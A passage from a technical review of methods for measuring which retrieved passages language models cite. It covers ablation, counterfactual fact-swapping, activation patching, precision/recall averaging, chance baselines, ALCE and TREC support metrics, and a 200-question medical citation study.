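Ru and colleagues' results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2024 they paired two search tools with four models (GPT-4, Mixtral 8x7B and two sizes of Llama 3) and tested the eight combinations on 4,162 questions. Context utilisation was only 55–61%. A better search tool raised the share of reference claims found in the passages from 74% to 84% but left utilisation almost unchanged. Telling the model to make fuller use of the passages and avoid noise raised utilisation from 59% to 64%, but also raised noise sensitivity from 35% to 38%.

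Relevant noise was far more common than irrelevant noise, at 26–37% of claims compared with 4–6%. Ru and colleagues infer that models tend to rely on all of a relevant passage, including the parts that don't help. That is plausible, but some of the difference probably comes from extra details that are true, which models are most likely to take from passages on the right subject.

The RAGChecker paper validated the tool by comparing its scores with people's preferences between pairs of answers. The correlation was 0.62, compared with 0.70 between two people. This supports RAGChecker's overall scores for correctness and completeness, but it doesn't directly test the tool's measures of context utilisation or noise sensitivity.

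### Removing and replacing passages

An evaluator can test whether a passage influenced the answer by removing it and running the question again. Jain and Vedam (2026) tested this approach in *CUE-R* on multi-hop questions from the HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA datasets. They gave the model five passages and asked for an answer, a confidence level and a list of the passages it had relied on. They then picked one passage, preferably one that the model had listed and the dataset recorded as evidence. They ran the question three more times, once with that passage removed, once with it replaced by a passage that didn't support the answer, and once with a second copy of it added.

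The share of correct answers changed as follows:

| | Qwen-3 8B, HotpotQA (200 questions) | Qwen-3 8B, 2WikiMultihopQA (100) | GPT-5.2, HotpotQA (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 58.5% | 54% | 69% |
| One removed | 28.5% | 39% | 48% |
| One replaced | 27% | 37% | 49% |
| One duplicated | 58.5% | 51% | 67% |

Qwen got 22% right on HotpotQA with no passages. Removing one well-chosen passage out of five lowered its accuracy by about 30 percentage points, which was most of the benefit of retrieval. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by 20 or 21 points. Duplicating a passage made no clear difference to either model's accuracy.

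Jain and Vedam also scored how much the model's behaviour changed on a scale from 0 to 1, combining changes in its list of passages, its answer and its confidence level. On HotpotQA, Qwen's score was 0.63 for removal and 0.07 for duplication. The removal score is partly automatic, because the model can't list a passage that has been removed. The small duplication score is more informative, because it means that a second copy shifted what the model reported using, or its confidence, even though accuracy stayed the same.

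Removing one passage at a time can miss useful evidence when either of two passages is enough for the model to answer correctly. For 51 HotpotQA questions, Jain and Vedam removed each of two supporting passages separately and then together. Removing either one lowered the average overlap between the model's answer and the right answer by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, while removing both lowered it by 0.49. In 7 of the 51 cases, removing either passage alone did no harm but removing both led to a wrong answer, so a test of single removals would have labelled both passages unnecessary.

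Facts learned in training have the same effect as a second passage. If the model learned in training that the Thames flows through London, removing passage 5 won't change the answer, even if the model had used that passage. A changed answer doesn't prove that the model used the passage either, since removing it also shortens the prompt and shifts the model's attention to other text. Jain and Vedam describe their results as sensitivity to a change in the prompt and don't claim to prove causation.

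The expense limits how widely anyone can use the method. With ten passages, each question takes 11 runs: the original and one for each removal. Faizan and Alharthi designed a system that compares citations with influence and gives each passage one of four labels:

| | Removal changes the output | Removal changes little |
|---|---|---|
| **Cited** | Used | "Hallucinated citation" |
| **Not cited** | Uncited but influential | Low influence |

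They skipped the removal step when they ran all 7,405 test questions because it would have raised the cost about tenfold. They illustrate the labels with one question, for which seven uncited passages counted as influential. But they set the threshold for influence at each question's median score, so about half the passages are labelled influential unless the effects are tiny. The labels are useful for organising an audit, but that example is weak evidence of how often uncited passages really matter.

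### Changing a fact in every passage

Abbas and colleagues handle repeated evidence by changing a fact everywhere it occurs, without removing any passages. They find a date or other number that appears in both the answer and the passages, replace it in the passages with a false value, and ask the question again. The claim came from the passages if the model gives the false value, and from memory if it gives the original one.

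For example, when the iPhone's release year was changed to 1967 in the retrieved passages, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that the first iPhone came out on June 29, 1967. This is false, but the citation is faithful. When the founding date of the Seljuk Empire was changed to 1866, the same model wrote 1037, which is correct, but cited two passages that no longer contained that date.

Across six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2–15.7% of the claims that could be classified came from the model's memory rather than the passages. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the share rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. The four larger models cited a source for 89–100% of claims from memory, about the same as for claims from the passages, so a citation doesn't indicate which of the two a claim came from.

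These rates depend on how far the researchers move the date. For Qwen2.5-7B, changing it by two to five years gave a rate of 4.6%, but changing it by 120 to 200 years gave 16.3%. Rejecting an absurd date is arguably reasonable, so the lower figure is the better estimate of how often the model ordinarily relies on memory. The method is also easy to get wrong. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the text of each passage but not its title, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" still showed the original year. Correcting this cut Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%.

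In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model repeated the false value but also gave the true one and remarked that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as claims from the passages, which is debatable. Excluding them would have raised the model's rate of answering from memory from 13.3% to 20%. More capable models may give both values more often, which would make the test harder to interpret.

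Abbas and colleagues also used the altered facts to test the records of use that take less compute. They measured how well each one separated remembered claims from those taken from the passages, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing single passages scored 0.54–0.67, depending on the model. Checking support with a small natural language inference model scored 0.45–0.55, which is no better than chance.

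They say support checks failed because a model answering from memory will choose a passage that agrees with what it remembers. That argument holds for ordinary passages, where a post-rationalised citation can support the claim. It doesn't explain their own result, because the altered passages contradicted the remembered claims. A competent check should have caught the contradiction, so the inference models were probably bad at noticing a changed date.

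If fewer than one claim in six comes from memory, as this test suggests, citations are usually a reasonable record of which passages the model used, at least for small models on factual questions. An evaluator could record citations for every question and change facts in a sample to estimate how many citations are post-rationalised. The test only covers claims that contain a number, though. About 70% of answers in the main dataset had a suitable one, compared with roughly 20% in two others. Abbas and colleagues didn't test any of the large commercial models.

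### Attention scores

A language model draws on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. As it writes each word, the model assigns weights to the text so far and mixes in information from each part according to its weight. Adding up the weights on a passage gives a rough measure of how much the model drew on it. *FACTUM* (2026) uses such scores to detect unsupported citations, and other researchers use them to improve citations.

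The scores come from the same run as the answer, so they add little computation. But the evaluator needs access to the model's internal calculations, which providers of closed models don't usually give. A passage can also have a high weight without contributing to the right answer. *Warranted Attention* (2026) explains that a piece of text contributes its weight multiplied by a list of numbers representing its content, and that the effect on the output depends on those numbers, the other text and later processing.

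### How one small model decides to cite

A more ambitious approach is to work out what inside the model causes it to write a citation. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) does this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

The experiment ran each short factual question twice, once with a one-sentence document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant sentence of the same form. For a question about Uganda's capital, for example, the relevant document stated that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The model was instructed to cite the document if it used it, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. Since everything else was the same, any difference between the two runs had to come from the document.

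The researchers then used activation patching. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each word or part of a word. The researchers copied some activations from one run into the other, left the rest alone, and checked whether the output changed. If copying activations from the run with the relevant document into the run with the irrelevant one makes the model cite, those activations carry information that leads to a citation. Copying in the opposite direction shows which activations the model needs in order to cite.

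Van Dort and Heuss measured the effect right after the answer, where the model either opens a bracket to start a citation or ends the sentence with a full stop. They compared how strongly it preferred the bracket in each run:

patching score = (patched run − irrelevant run) ÷ (relevant run − irrelevant run)

A score of 0 means that the copied activations made no difference, and 1 means that they fully restored the preference for a citation.

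Much of the effect came from matching names. In the earliest layer, the model added information to the word "Uganda" in the document. It then passed this information to "Uganda" in the question, in effect marking the name as one the document had mentioned. Swapping the activations at that word in the question between the two runs was enough to restore or stop the citation, even though the question was identical in both.

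Many components in the middle and later layers then contributed to the decision to cite. Disrupting one of them removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite, but restoring any single component typically brought back only 10–30%. This suggests that the model cites only when several conditions hold at once.

The activations at the answer ("Kampala") were not among the most important, but they should have been if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model may produce the citation through a shortcut that runs in parallel with answering the question. This would help explain how a few planted words could lead the model to cite a Batman episode.

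The experiment probably overstates how much the model relies on the shortcut. The irrelevant sentences were about other subjects, so a matching name was always enough to tell the two documents apart. A harder test would use a sentence that mentions Uganda but not its capital, to see whether the model still cites it.

Van Dort and Heuss checked that they had found the right components by strengthening or weakening the components' outputs. Strengthening them by 20% restored more than 90% of the citations that the model had wrongly left out. Weakening them by 40% suppressed 9 of 13 spurious citations and slightly reduced answer accuracy. The direction of both results is convincing, but 13 cases are too few to estimate the suppression rate reliably.

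The same adjustment did little for harder questions. On 6,808 questions from HotpotQA, where the model had to choose among several documents, it originally cited exactly the required documents 0.1% of the time. Strengthening the components by 20% raised this to 2.4%. The strict scoring counted some near misses as failures, such as answers that said "from Document 1" instead of using a bracket, but the model still failed on nearly every question.

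Strengthening the components also raised the share of correct answers on HotpotQA from 55% to 64%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that citing and answering are separate processes, since the components evidently affect both. Van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produces its answers, so they can't show how much the two overlap.

The study examined one small model and located the components using questions built on a single template, each with one short document. Larger models, and models trained to cite, may work differently.

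## Computing precision and recall and reading the scores

Once an evaluator has a relevance label for every retrieved passage and a record of what the model cited, computing selection precision and recall is a matter of counting. The same counts can still give quite different scores, depending on how the evaluator averages them and handles a few awkward cases. Take three questions with ten retrieved passages each:

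| | Relevant | Cited | Relevant and cited | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/1 = 1 |
| Question 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0/3 = 0 | Undefined |
| **Total** | **5** | **9** | **3** | | |

Recall is undefined for question 3 because the model had nothing relevant to cite, so the formula divides zero by zero.

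### Pooled and per-question averages

One way to combine the questions is to add up the counts before dividing. This is called pooling, or micro-averaging:

pooled precision = (2 + 1 + 0) ÷ (5 + 1 + 3) = 3/9 ≈ 0.33

pooled recall = (2 + 1 + 0) ÷ (4 + 1 + 0) = 3/5 = 0.60

The alternative is to score each question separately and then average the scores, which is called macro-averaging:

per-question precision = (0.40 + 1 + 0) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.47

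per-question recall = (0.50 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.75

Pooled precision is the chance that a citation picked at random from all nine is relevant. It suits someone who wants to know how many bad citations a system produces overall. Pooling gives more weight to questions with many citations, and question 1 supplies five of the nine. Per-question precision gives every question the same weight, so it better describes what a user can expect from a single answer. It is higher here because the one good citation on question 2 counts as much as all five on question 1. Recall can also be pooled or averaged per question, but pooled recall gives more weight to questions with many relevant passages.

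Both averages are legitimate, but a reader needs to know which one a table contains. *TaxoBench* (2026), which tests how many of the papers in expert surveys an AI research agent can find, combines pooled recall with per-survey precision in the same table. It then computes F1, a common summary of the two scores, from this mixture:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An appendix explains the mixture and reports that confirming which recall formula matched the published figures required comparing six candidates. Per-survey recall would have been 0.5–1.7 percentage points higher, with the agents in the same order. The choice matters more when questions differ greatly in size, and in the three-question example it changes recall by 15 points. Kim and colleagues pooled their medical scores, while *LLMs as Assessors* reports both averages, which takes almost no extra work.

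### What random citing would score

A precision of 0.33 is hard to interpret without knowing what a model could score by guessing. Suppose a model cites the same number of passages per question as before but picks them at random. The number of relevant passages it cites will be, on average:

expected relevant citations = passages cited × (relevant passages ÷ retrieved passages)

- Question 1: 5 × 4/10 = 2
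- Question 2: 1 × 1/10 = 0.1
- Question 3: 3 × 0/10 = 0

The total is 2.1, so random citing would have a pooled precision of 2.1/9 ≈ 0.23 and a pooled recall of 2.1/5 = 0.42.

The model cited three relevant passages, 0.9 more than random citing would find on average. The whole advantage comes from question 2. On question 1, two of the model's five citations were relevant, which is exactly the average for random citing. Random citing would find three or more relevant passages about 31% of the time, so these results are weak evidence that the model selects better than chance.

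The model made most of its citations on question 1, where four in ten passages were relevant, and this raises precision even if it chooses blindly among the ten. The chance baseline of 0.23 accounts for this. The overall base rate, 5/30 ≈ 0.17, does not, because it is the expected precision if the model picked its nine citations at random from all 30 passages. The model looks twice as good as chance when compared with the overall base rate, but only 1.4 times as good when compared with 0.23.

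Citing more passages when more of them are useful is arguably a sign of good judgement, but comparison with the chance baseline doesn't measure this, because the baseline takes the number of citations as given. For the same reason, it doesn't reveal the mistake on question 3, where the model should have cited nothing and random citing also scores zero. The baseline tests only which passages the model picks, so the evaluator has to check the number of citations separately.

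Per-question averages need their own baseline. Random citing would have a per-question precision of (0.4 + 0.1 + 0) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.17, which equals the overall base rate only because every question has ten passages and at least one citation. Its per-question recall would be (0.5 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.30. The model's scores of 0.47 and 0.75 are at least 2.5 times as high, which makes the model look much better than the pooled comparison does. The difference is due to the single citation on question 2.

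If a model cites passages at random, its recall will on average equal the share of the retrieved passages it cites. A model that cites eight of ten passages at random will have a recall of about 0.8, so a high recall score is hard to interpret without the number of citations.

### Questions with no relevant passage

Questions like question 3 are common in practice. In the medical study, 31% of questions had no relevant passage among the 16 retrieved. These questions don't affect pooled recall, but the evaluator has to decide whether and how to count them in the per-question average. Leaving question 3 out gives a recall of 0.75. Scoring it as 1, on the grounds that the model missed nothing, gives 0.83, and scoring it as 0 gives 0.50.

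Precision is also undefined when a model cites nothing. If the model had rightly cited nothing for question 3, its pooled precision would have risen from 0.33 to 0.50. Its average per-question precision would have been 0.70 with the question left out and 0.80 with the question scored as 1. Scoring the question as 0 would have left the average at 0.47, giving the model no credit for correctly citing nothing.

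Leaving questions without citations out of the precision calculation can also raise a model's score when it fails to cite relevant passages. If the model had cited nothing for question 1, its per-question precision would have risen from 0.47 to 0.50, even though it would have missed four relevant passages. Its recall would have fallen from 0.75 to 0.50, which is one reason to always report the two scores together.

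The clearest solution is to report questions with no relevant passage separately and give the share for which the model cited nothing. The example has one such question, and the model cited something for it, so the share is zero.

### What counts as a citation

Precision and recall usually exclude self-generated references. If the model had also named three sources from outside the retrieved sets, its pooled precision would still be 3/9, whereas counting the three as errors would lower it to 3/12. Neither figure is ideal, since some of the three may be good sources. Reporting that a quarter of the model's references were self-generated lets readers judge.

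How references are matched to passages can also change the counts. Kim and colleagues let one reference match several retrieved passages when the passages came from the same document or had overlapping content. This is reasonable, but a model that names one useful article may then be counted as citing three passages, two of which don't help.

An answer may cite the same passage several times. Counting each passage once is the better rule, because selection is a choice among passages. If an answer cites a relevant passage after four sentences and an irrelevant one after a fifth, precision is 1/2 when each passage counts once and 4/5 when each citation marker counts. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) counts each cited document once per answer and scores support for individual claims separately.

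Finally, instructions that fix the number of citations can limit precision as well as recall. If the model in the example had to cite exactly three passages per question, it could make at most three relevant citations on question 1, one on question 2 and none on question 3. Its pooled precision would be at most 4/9 and its recall at most 4/5. When a prompt fixes the number of citations, the evaluator should report these limits along with the chance scores.

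### Repeated evidence

Passage recall is a poor measure when several passages contain the same fact. Suppose question 1 has two must-have statements, and three of its four relevant passages support the first statement while the fourth supports the second. A model that cites one passage for each statement has all the evidence it needs, while a model that cites two passages for the first statement has only half of it, yet both have a passage recall of 2/4.

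Coverage of must-have statements separates them:

coverage = must-have statements supported by a cited passage ÷ must-have statements supported by any retrieved passage

The model with evidence for both statements scores 2/2, and the model with two copies of the same evidence scores 1/2. Kim and colleagues use a similar measure for the search step, but they divide by all the must-have statements. Doing that here would be an unfair test of selection, because it would lower the model's score for facts that the search never found.

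In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how much repeated evidence affects published rankings. They used MMDocRAG, a benchmark in which a model answers questions from 15 text passages and images and cites the ones it used. In 28% of the questions they examined, at least one item outside the official evidence was enough to establish a required fact. In many cases, a sentence restated a number from a table or chart. The original scoring counted citations of these items as errors.

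Yuan and colleagues then rescored the published answers of 91 systems. Under their rule, a system lost no recall for skipping an official item if the items it cited covered the same facts. GPT-4.1 stayed in first place, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th and GPT-4.1 mini from 10th to 21st. Both had cited about five items per question. A fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B, from a family of models that cited two or fewer, rose from 20th to 4th. Among the 65 systems with an original F1 of at least 0.5, 11.4% of pairs switched order. Most of the change came from recall, and crediting valid copies in precision alone barely altered the ranking.

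These are older models, but the problem lies in the scoring, so it would affect newer ones too. A weakness of the study is that an LLM, Claude, made all the original labels. Two people checked 60 questions across two benchmarks and found that most of Claude's errors were copies of the evidence that it had missed, which suggests that repeated evidence is even more common than the labels indicate.

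The drawback of coverage is that someone has to label which statement each passage supports. Yuan and colleagues tried to replace this labeling with matches on numbers and quoted phrases, but only 21% of the resulting links between items and facts were correct.

Precision can also count different kinds of unhelpful citations as the same error. *CiteEval* (2025) has raters identify whether such a citation is irrelevant, redundant, or relevant but should be replaced by a better source. Only irrelevant citations should count as errors when computing selection precision.

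### Confidence intervals

A score from a sample of questions needs a confidence interval to show how much it might change with a different sample. A common way to compute one is the bootstrap. The evaluator draws questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, until the new sample is as large as the original, and then recomputes the score. After thousands of repetitions, the range covering the middle 95% of the scores is the 95% confidence interval.

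Each draw should take a whole question with all its passages and citations. Citations for the same question share a topic and a retrieved set, so they tend to be good or bad together, and nine citations from three questions provide less information than nine from nine questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) warns that intervals are often too narrow when they ignore such groups. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, contains 1,200 comparisons between proposals, in 200 groups of six that share the same background literature. In that benchmark, drawing whole groups gave intervals 11–27% wider than drawing single comparisons.

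Questions that share the same passages should stay together too. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, can draw such groups. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) points out that drawing groups changes the interval but not the score.

The three-question example is far too small for a useful interval. Drawing three questions with replacement has 27 equally likely outcomes. One is question 3 three times, which gives a precision of 0, and another is question 2 three times, which gives a precision of 1. Each has a probability of 3.7%, more than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at either end, so the 95% interval for pooled precision runs from 0 to 1. Real tests are larger, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the standard interval formula, which relies on the central limit theorem, is unsuitable for tests with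 fewer than a few hundred data points.

Recall is also undefined for the draw that contains question 3 three times, so the evaluator needs a rule for undefined results. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of models given misleading text, excludes such a draw when computing the interval for the undefined measure but keeps it for the other measures.

Intervals become informative with a reasonable number of questions. Yuan and colleagues found that 11.4% of pairs were reversed, and resampling their 200 questions gave an interval of 8.5–14.8%. The exact share is uncertain, but the reversals clearly don't come from just a few odd questions.

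### Measures of citation support

Citation support has its own measures, which many papers also call "citation precision" and "citation recall". The two best-known versions come from ALCE, the 2023 benchmark by Gao and colleagues, and from the TREC evaluations of 2024 and 2025.

ALCE defines them as follows:

ALCE recall = sentences that their cited passages together fully support ÷ all sentences

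ALCE precision = citations that pass the test below ÷ all citations

In ALCE, a citation passes if the passages cited for its sentence together fully support that sentence and the citation is not superfluous. A citation is superfluous if its passage does not support the sentence on its own and the other cited passages together still fully support it.

In the TREC version, which Thakur and colleagues describe, a human or LLM judge gives each sentence a weight of 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none:

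weighted precision = sum of the weights ÷ sentences with a citation

weighted recall = sum of the weights ÷ all sentences

The judge reads only the first passage that each sentence cites. Participants could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, so Thakur and colleagues chose this rule to cover more questions.

To compare the measures, take the original Olympics question and its five passages, and suppose a model writes three sentences:

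| Sentence | Passages cited | ALCE recall | ALCE precision | TREC weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London hosted the 2012 Summer Olympics, where the United States won the most gold medals. | 1 (London as host), 4 (gold medals) | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 |
| The River Thames flows through London. | 5 (Thames), 3 (Rio) | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| It is 215 miles long. | None | 0 | No citations | 0 |

ALCE recall is 2/3 and ALCE precision is 3/4. TREC's weighted precision is 1.5/2 = 0.75 and its weighted recall is 1.5/3 = 0.50. Selection recall is 2/2, and selection precision is 2/4 because only passages 1 and 5 help answer the question.

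The two support precisions happen to be equal, but they are reduced for different reasons. ALCE penalises the useless citation of the Rio passage. TREC's judge never reads that passage, but gives the first sentence only partial credit because passage 1 doesn't mention the medals. If the model had cited the Rio passage before the Thames passage, weighted precision would have fallen to 0.25 and ALCE precision would have stayed the same.

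Both formulas have limitations. Weighted precision can't penalise any passage cited after the first, although Thakur and colleagues say it penalises excessive citation. It also equals weighted recall whenever every sentence has a citation.

ALCE can reject useful evidence. Suppose the first sentence also cited a second passage stating that London was the host. The sentence needs only one of these two passages, so ALCE would mark each of them as superfluous, and precision for that sentence would drop from 1 to 1/3. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula wrongly penalises passages that give partial support. Liu and colleagues had earlier used a fairer rule, which accepts partial support when no single cited passage supports the whole sentence. Gao and colleagues could not automate this rule because no model at the time could reliably recognise partial support.

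Other papers use the same names for different formulas. *MAVIS* (2025) averages the support weights within each sentence and then across sentences, which would give the Olympics answer a precision of 0.50 if we leave out the uncited sentence. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) notes that ARGUE, another evaluation method, requires every cited document to support the full sentence by itself, a test the first Olympics sentence would fail.

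In *Cite What You Explore* (2026), "citation precision" refers to relevance. The system cites links in a medical knowledge graph, and an LLM judges whether each is relevant to the patient's risk of a disease. The paper also compares separate scores for support and relevance over 40,000 observations and finds a correlation of only 0.23. About 42% of the observations were above the median on one score and below it on the other, compared with the 50% expected if the scores were unrelated.

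### Perfect support without an answer

If an answer to the Olympics question gives only the 2012 gold-medal winner and cites passage 4, it has perfect support but a selection precision of zero. High support is also easy to get on real questions. When Gao and colleagues copied the top search result word for word as the answer and cited it, they scored 99.4% on both ALCE citation measures, compared with about 73% for ChatGPT in 2023. Copying only the first two sentences scored 98.7%, but these answers contained 18.9% of the correct short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT. ALCE therefore scores correctness and fluency separately, and its citation scores are misleading without those scores.

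The 2025 TREC results show the same pattern among systems that research teams submitted. Upadhyay and colleagues report support scores from human assessors for more than 50 submissions on 17 questions, each a few sentences long and covering several topics. Weighted precision ranged from 0.03 to 0.84, and a typical submission scored a little over 0.4. The median in 2024 was 0.52, but the difference isn't evidence of decline, because the 2024 questions were shorter and the systems were different.

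For 20 of the 2025 submissions, the assessors also measured the share of must-have statements that the answer fully included, using 22 questions. The submissions with the best support were among the worst on this measure:

| Submission | Weighted precision (support) | Must-have statements included |
|---|---|---|
| no-llm-refined | 0.84 | 6% |
| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 0.79 | 19% |
| wingii-3-rl-refined | 0.69 | 18% |
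| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 0.37 | 37% |
| Kun-Third | 0.36 | 39% |

Of the 20 submissions, no-llm-refined had the highest support score but included the fewest must-have statements. Its name suggests that it mostly copied text from the passages instead of having an LLM write the answer, which would explain both results. A bad search doesn't seem to have caused the omissions, because the submission used a ranked list that the organisers supplied, and another submission in the same task, IDACCS-nugg-gpt-4-1, included 29% of the must-have statements.

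But high support doesn't always come at the expense of content. Several submissions did badly on support and also included few must-have statements. For example, genSubQ_merge scored 0.03 on support and included 22% of the must-have statements. The two scores measure different things, and neither is a selection score. An answer can omit a must-have statement because the search missed it, or because the model overlooked the passage or used it badly.

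Comparing weighted precision with weighted recall also shows how often a system left sentences uncited. The submission grilllab-gpt45-gen scored 0.51 for precision but only 0.31 for recall, which implies that roughly 40% of its sentences had no citation. Citing too little was therefore part of its problem, which the precision score alone would not show.

### What a published score should state

A reader needs the following details to interpret a selection score or compare it with another:

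- Whether the score measures selection or citation support, with the exact formula.
- The test of relevance, and who or what applied it.
- The model version and the instructions about citing, including any minimum or maximum number of citations.
- The number of questions, the number of passages retrieved for each, and the average numbers of relevant and cited passages.
- Whether the averages are pooled or per-question, and preferably both.
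- The score that random citing would get with the same number of citations per question.
- How many questions had no relevant passage, how often the model cited nothing for them, and how the averages treat undefined scores.
- The share of references that were self-generated, and whether repeated citations of one passage count once.
- Coverage of must-have statements, if the retrieved passages repeat one another.
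- A 95% confidence interval from resampling whole questions, or larger groups if questions share passages.

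## A full measurement on 200 medical questions

In November 2025, Kim and colleagues published one of the largest hand-labelled measurements of evidence selection. They scored retrieval, selection and writing separately, so their results can show at which stage an answer went wrong. They tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, two models from 2024 that stronger ones have since replaced. They ran the test offline on stored questions, which is typical for detailed checks of evidence. Zhao et al. (2026) reviewed evaluations of retrieval in health care and found few such checks in tests closer to clinical use.

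### Questions, passages and labels

Half of the questions came from *K-QA* (Manes, Ronn and colleagues, 2024), which collected questions that real patients sent to doctors through K Health, an online clinic. Physicians spent about 400 hours answering 201 of them. Other doctors then divided the answers into short statements and marked each one "must have" or "nice to have".

The other 100 were multiple-choice questions from MedBullets, a collection for students preparing for the United States Medical Licensing Examination. MedBullets includes an expert's explanation for each question but no list of must-have statements, so Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o write the lists. The 200 questions had 1,925 must-have statements in total. The doctors' lists in K-QA average 4.4 statements per question, so GPT-4o probably wrote about three-quarters of them. The relevance labels for the exam questions therefore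 depend partly on statements written by one of the models being tested.

For each question, the medical search tool MedCPT returned 16 passages from a collection of PubMed articles, Wikipedia, textbooks, clinical guidelines and StatPearls, an educational reference for clinicians. Each model answered every question once with the passages and once without them, which gave 800 answers. Both times, it had to put numbered citations after the statements that needed them and list its references at the end. When it had passages, it was also allowed to use outside sources.

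Eighteen people made 80,502 judgments. Nine medical students and graduates labelled the passages and matched the references, and nine residents and clinical fellows judged the answers. At each stage, two people independently labelled a sample, and the last column gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha:

| Stage | What the annotators judged | Judgments | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Whether a passage supports a must-have statement | 30,800 | 0.757 |
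| Selection | Whether a reference came from a particular passage | 26,032 | 0.926 |
| Factuality | Whether a statement in an answer is true | 15,970 | 0.512 |
| Completeness | Whether an answer includes a must-have statement | 7,700 | 0.742 |

Annotators made the selection judgments by comparing each of 1,627 references with the 16 passages for its question. They looked at the title, source and web address, and at what the model had cited the reference for. Agreement was high because this work is mostly clerical, but agreement on factuality was only moderate. Kim and colleagues argue that comparisons between models are still reliable because the same person judged all four answers to a question. This protects against one annotator being stricter than another, but differences of one or two percentage points between models remain doubtful.

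The relevance labels follow the must-have test and count partial support. The training examples show how the annotators distinguished partial support from none. A passage that lists nausea as a side effect of the antidepressant Lexapro, but not diarrhoea or constipation, partly supports a statement that names all three. A passage advising people with diabetes to limit sweets to once or twice a week gives no support to the statement that they should avoid sweets.

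This test accepts partial support, but only for must-have statements, so evidence for a nice-to-have statement doesn't count. The copy of K-QA on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, includes the question "Am I contagious with respiratory infection?" Its only must-have statement is that most respiratory tract infections are contagious. Eight others are nice to have, including that washing hands reduces transmission. If a model gives that advice and cites a good passage on hand-washing, the citation counts as irrelevant unless the passage also supports the must-have statement. Some of the citations counted as irrelevant in the study were probably harmless in this way.

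### What the search found

Only 22% of the retrieved passages were relevant, or about 3.5 of the 16 for an average question. For 31% of questions, no retrieved passage was relevant. The search did worse on exam questions (15% of passages relevant) than on patients' questions (28%). Kim and colleagues suggest that the long case histories in exam questions make it harder for the search to pick out the details that matter.

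The search tool also ranked passages poorly. The top passage was irrelevant for 82% of exam questions and 63% of patients' questions. Together, the 16 passages supported only 33% of the must-have statements, so even a model that selected evidence perfectly would have had to supply the rest from memory or leave them out.

### What the models cited

GPT-4o gave 4.9 references per question on average, of which 4.4 matched retrieved passages. Llama gave 4.5, of which 2.8 matched. The table compares the pooled selection scores with the chance baseline, which is approximate because the paper gives only average numbers of citations:

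| | GPT-4o | Random citing | Llama-3.1-8B | Random citing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant citations per question | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Irrelevant citations per question | 2.6 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Selection precision | 0.412 | 0.22 | 0.430 | 0.22 |
| Selection recall | 0.486 | 0.28 | 0.275 | 0.18 |

Both models cited retrieved passages with nearly twice the precision of random citing, but more than half of these citations were irrelevant.

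The two models were about equally good at telling relevant passages from irrelevant ones. GPT-4o had higher recall mainly because it cited more of the retrieved passages. Llama often cited outside sources instead, which the instructions allowed, so a stricter prompt might have raised its recall.

Much of the low precision comes from the 31% of questions with no relevant passage, where every citation of a retrieved passage was wrong. If the models spread their citations evenly across questions, their precision on the remaining 69% would be about 0.60 for GPT-4o and 0.62 for Llama, compared with about 0.31 for random citing. The true figures depend on how often the models cited passages when none were relevant, which the paper doesn't report. Citing a useless passage is still a mistake, but failing to notice that the search found nothing relevant is a different problem from choosing badly among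 good and bad passages.

Some of the paper's statements don't match its averages. The introduction describes irrelevant citations as nearly twice as frequent as relevant ones, but they were about 1.4 times as frequent for GPT-4o (2.6 to 1.8) and 1.3 times as frequent for Llama (1.6 to 1.2).

Llama's recall appears as about 28% in one place and 34% in another, a gap too large to come from rounding. The higher figure matches the averages, because 1.2 relevant citations out of 3.5 relevant passages is 34%. The reference counts are also inconsistent. Averages of 4.9 and 4.5 references per question over 200 questions imply 1,880 references, but the annotators matched only 1,627.

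Both discrepancies could come from how matches are counted. One reference could match several passages, and two references could match the same passage. If the averages count every match but recall counts each passage once, the averages would exceed the number of references and overstate recall. This explanation is a guess, but if it is right, the comparison with chance wouldn't change much, because random citing would also have lower recall.

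### References from outside the retrieved set

Self-generated references made up 10.2% of GPT-4o's references and 37.8% of Llama's. Kim and colleagues searched for them online and could not find 13.3% of GPT-4o's or 77.2% of Llama's. Many of Llama's had invented titles, authors or journals. Overall, about 1% of GPT-4o's references and 29% of Llama's were therefore unverifiable.

The selection scores exclude these self-generated references, which makes Llama look better than it would to a reader. Counting them all as errors would lower precision from 0.412 to about 0.37 for GPT-4o and from 0.430 to about 0.27 for Llama. That would be too harsh on GPT-4o, since most of its self-generated references were real, but it is closer to what a reader of Llama's answers would experience.

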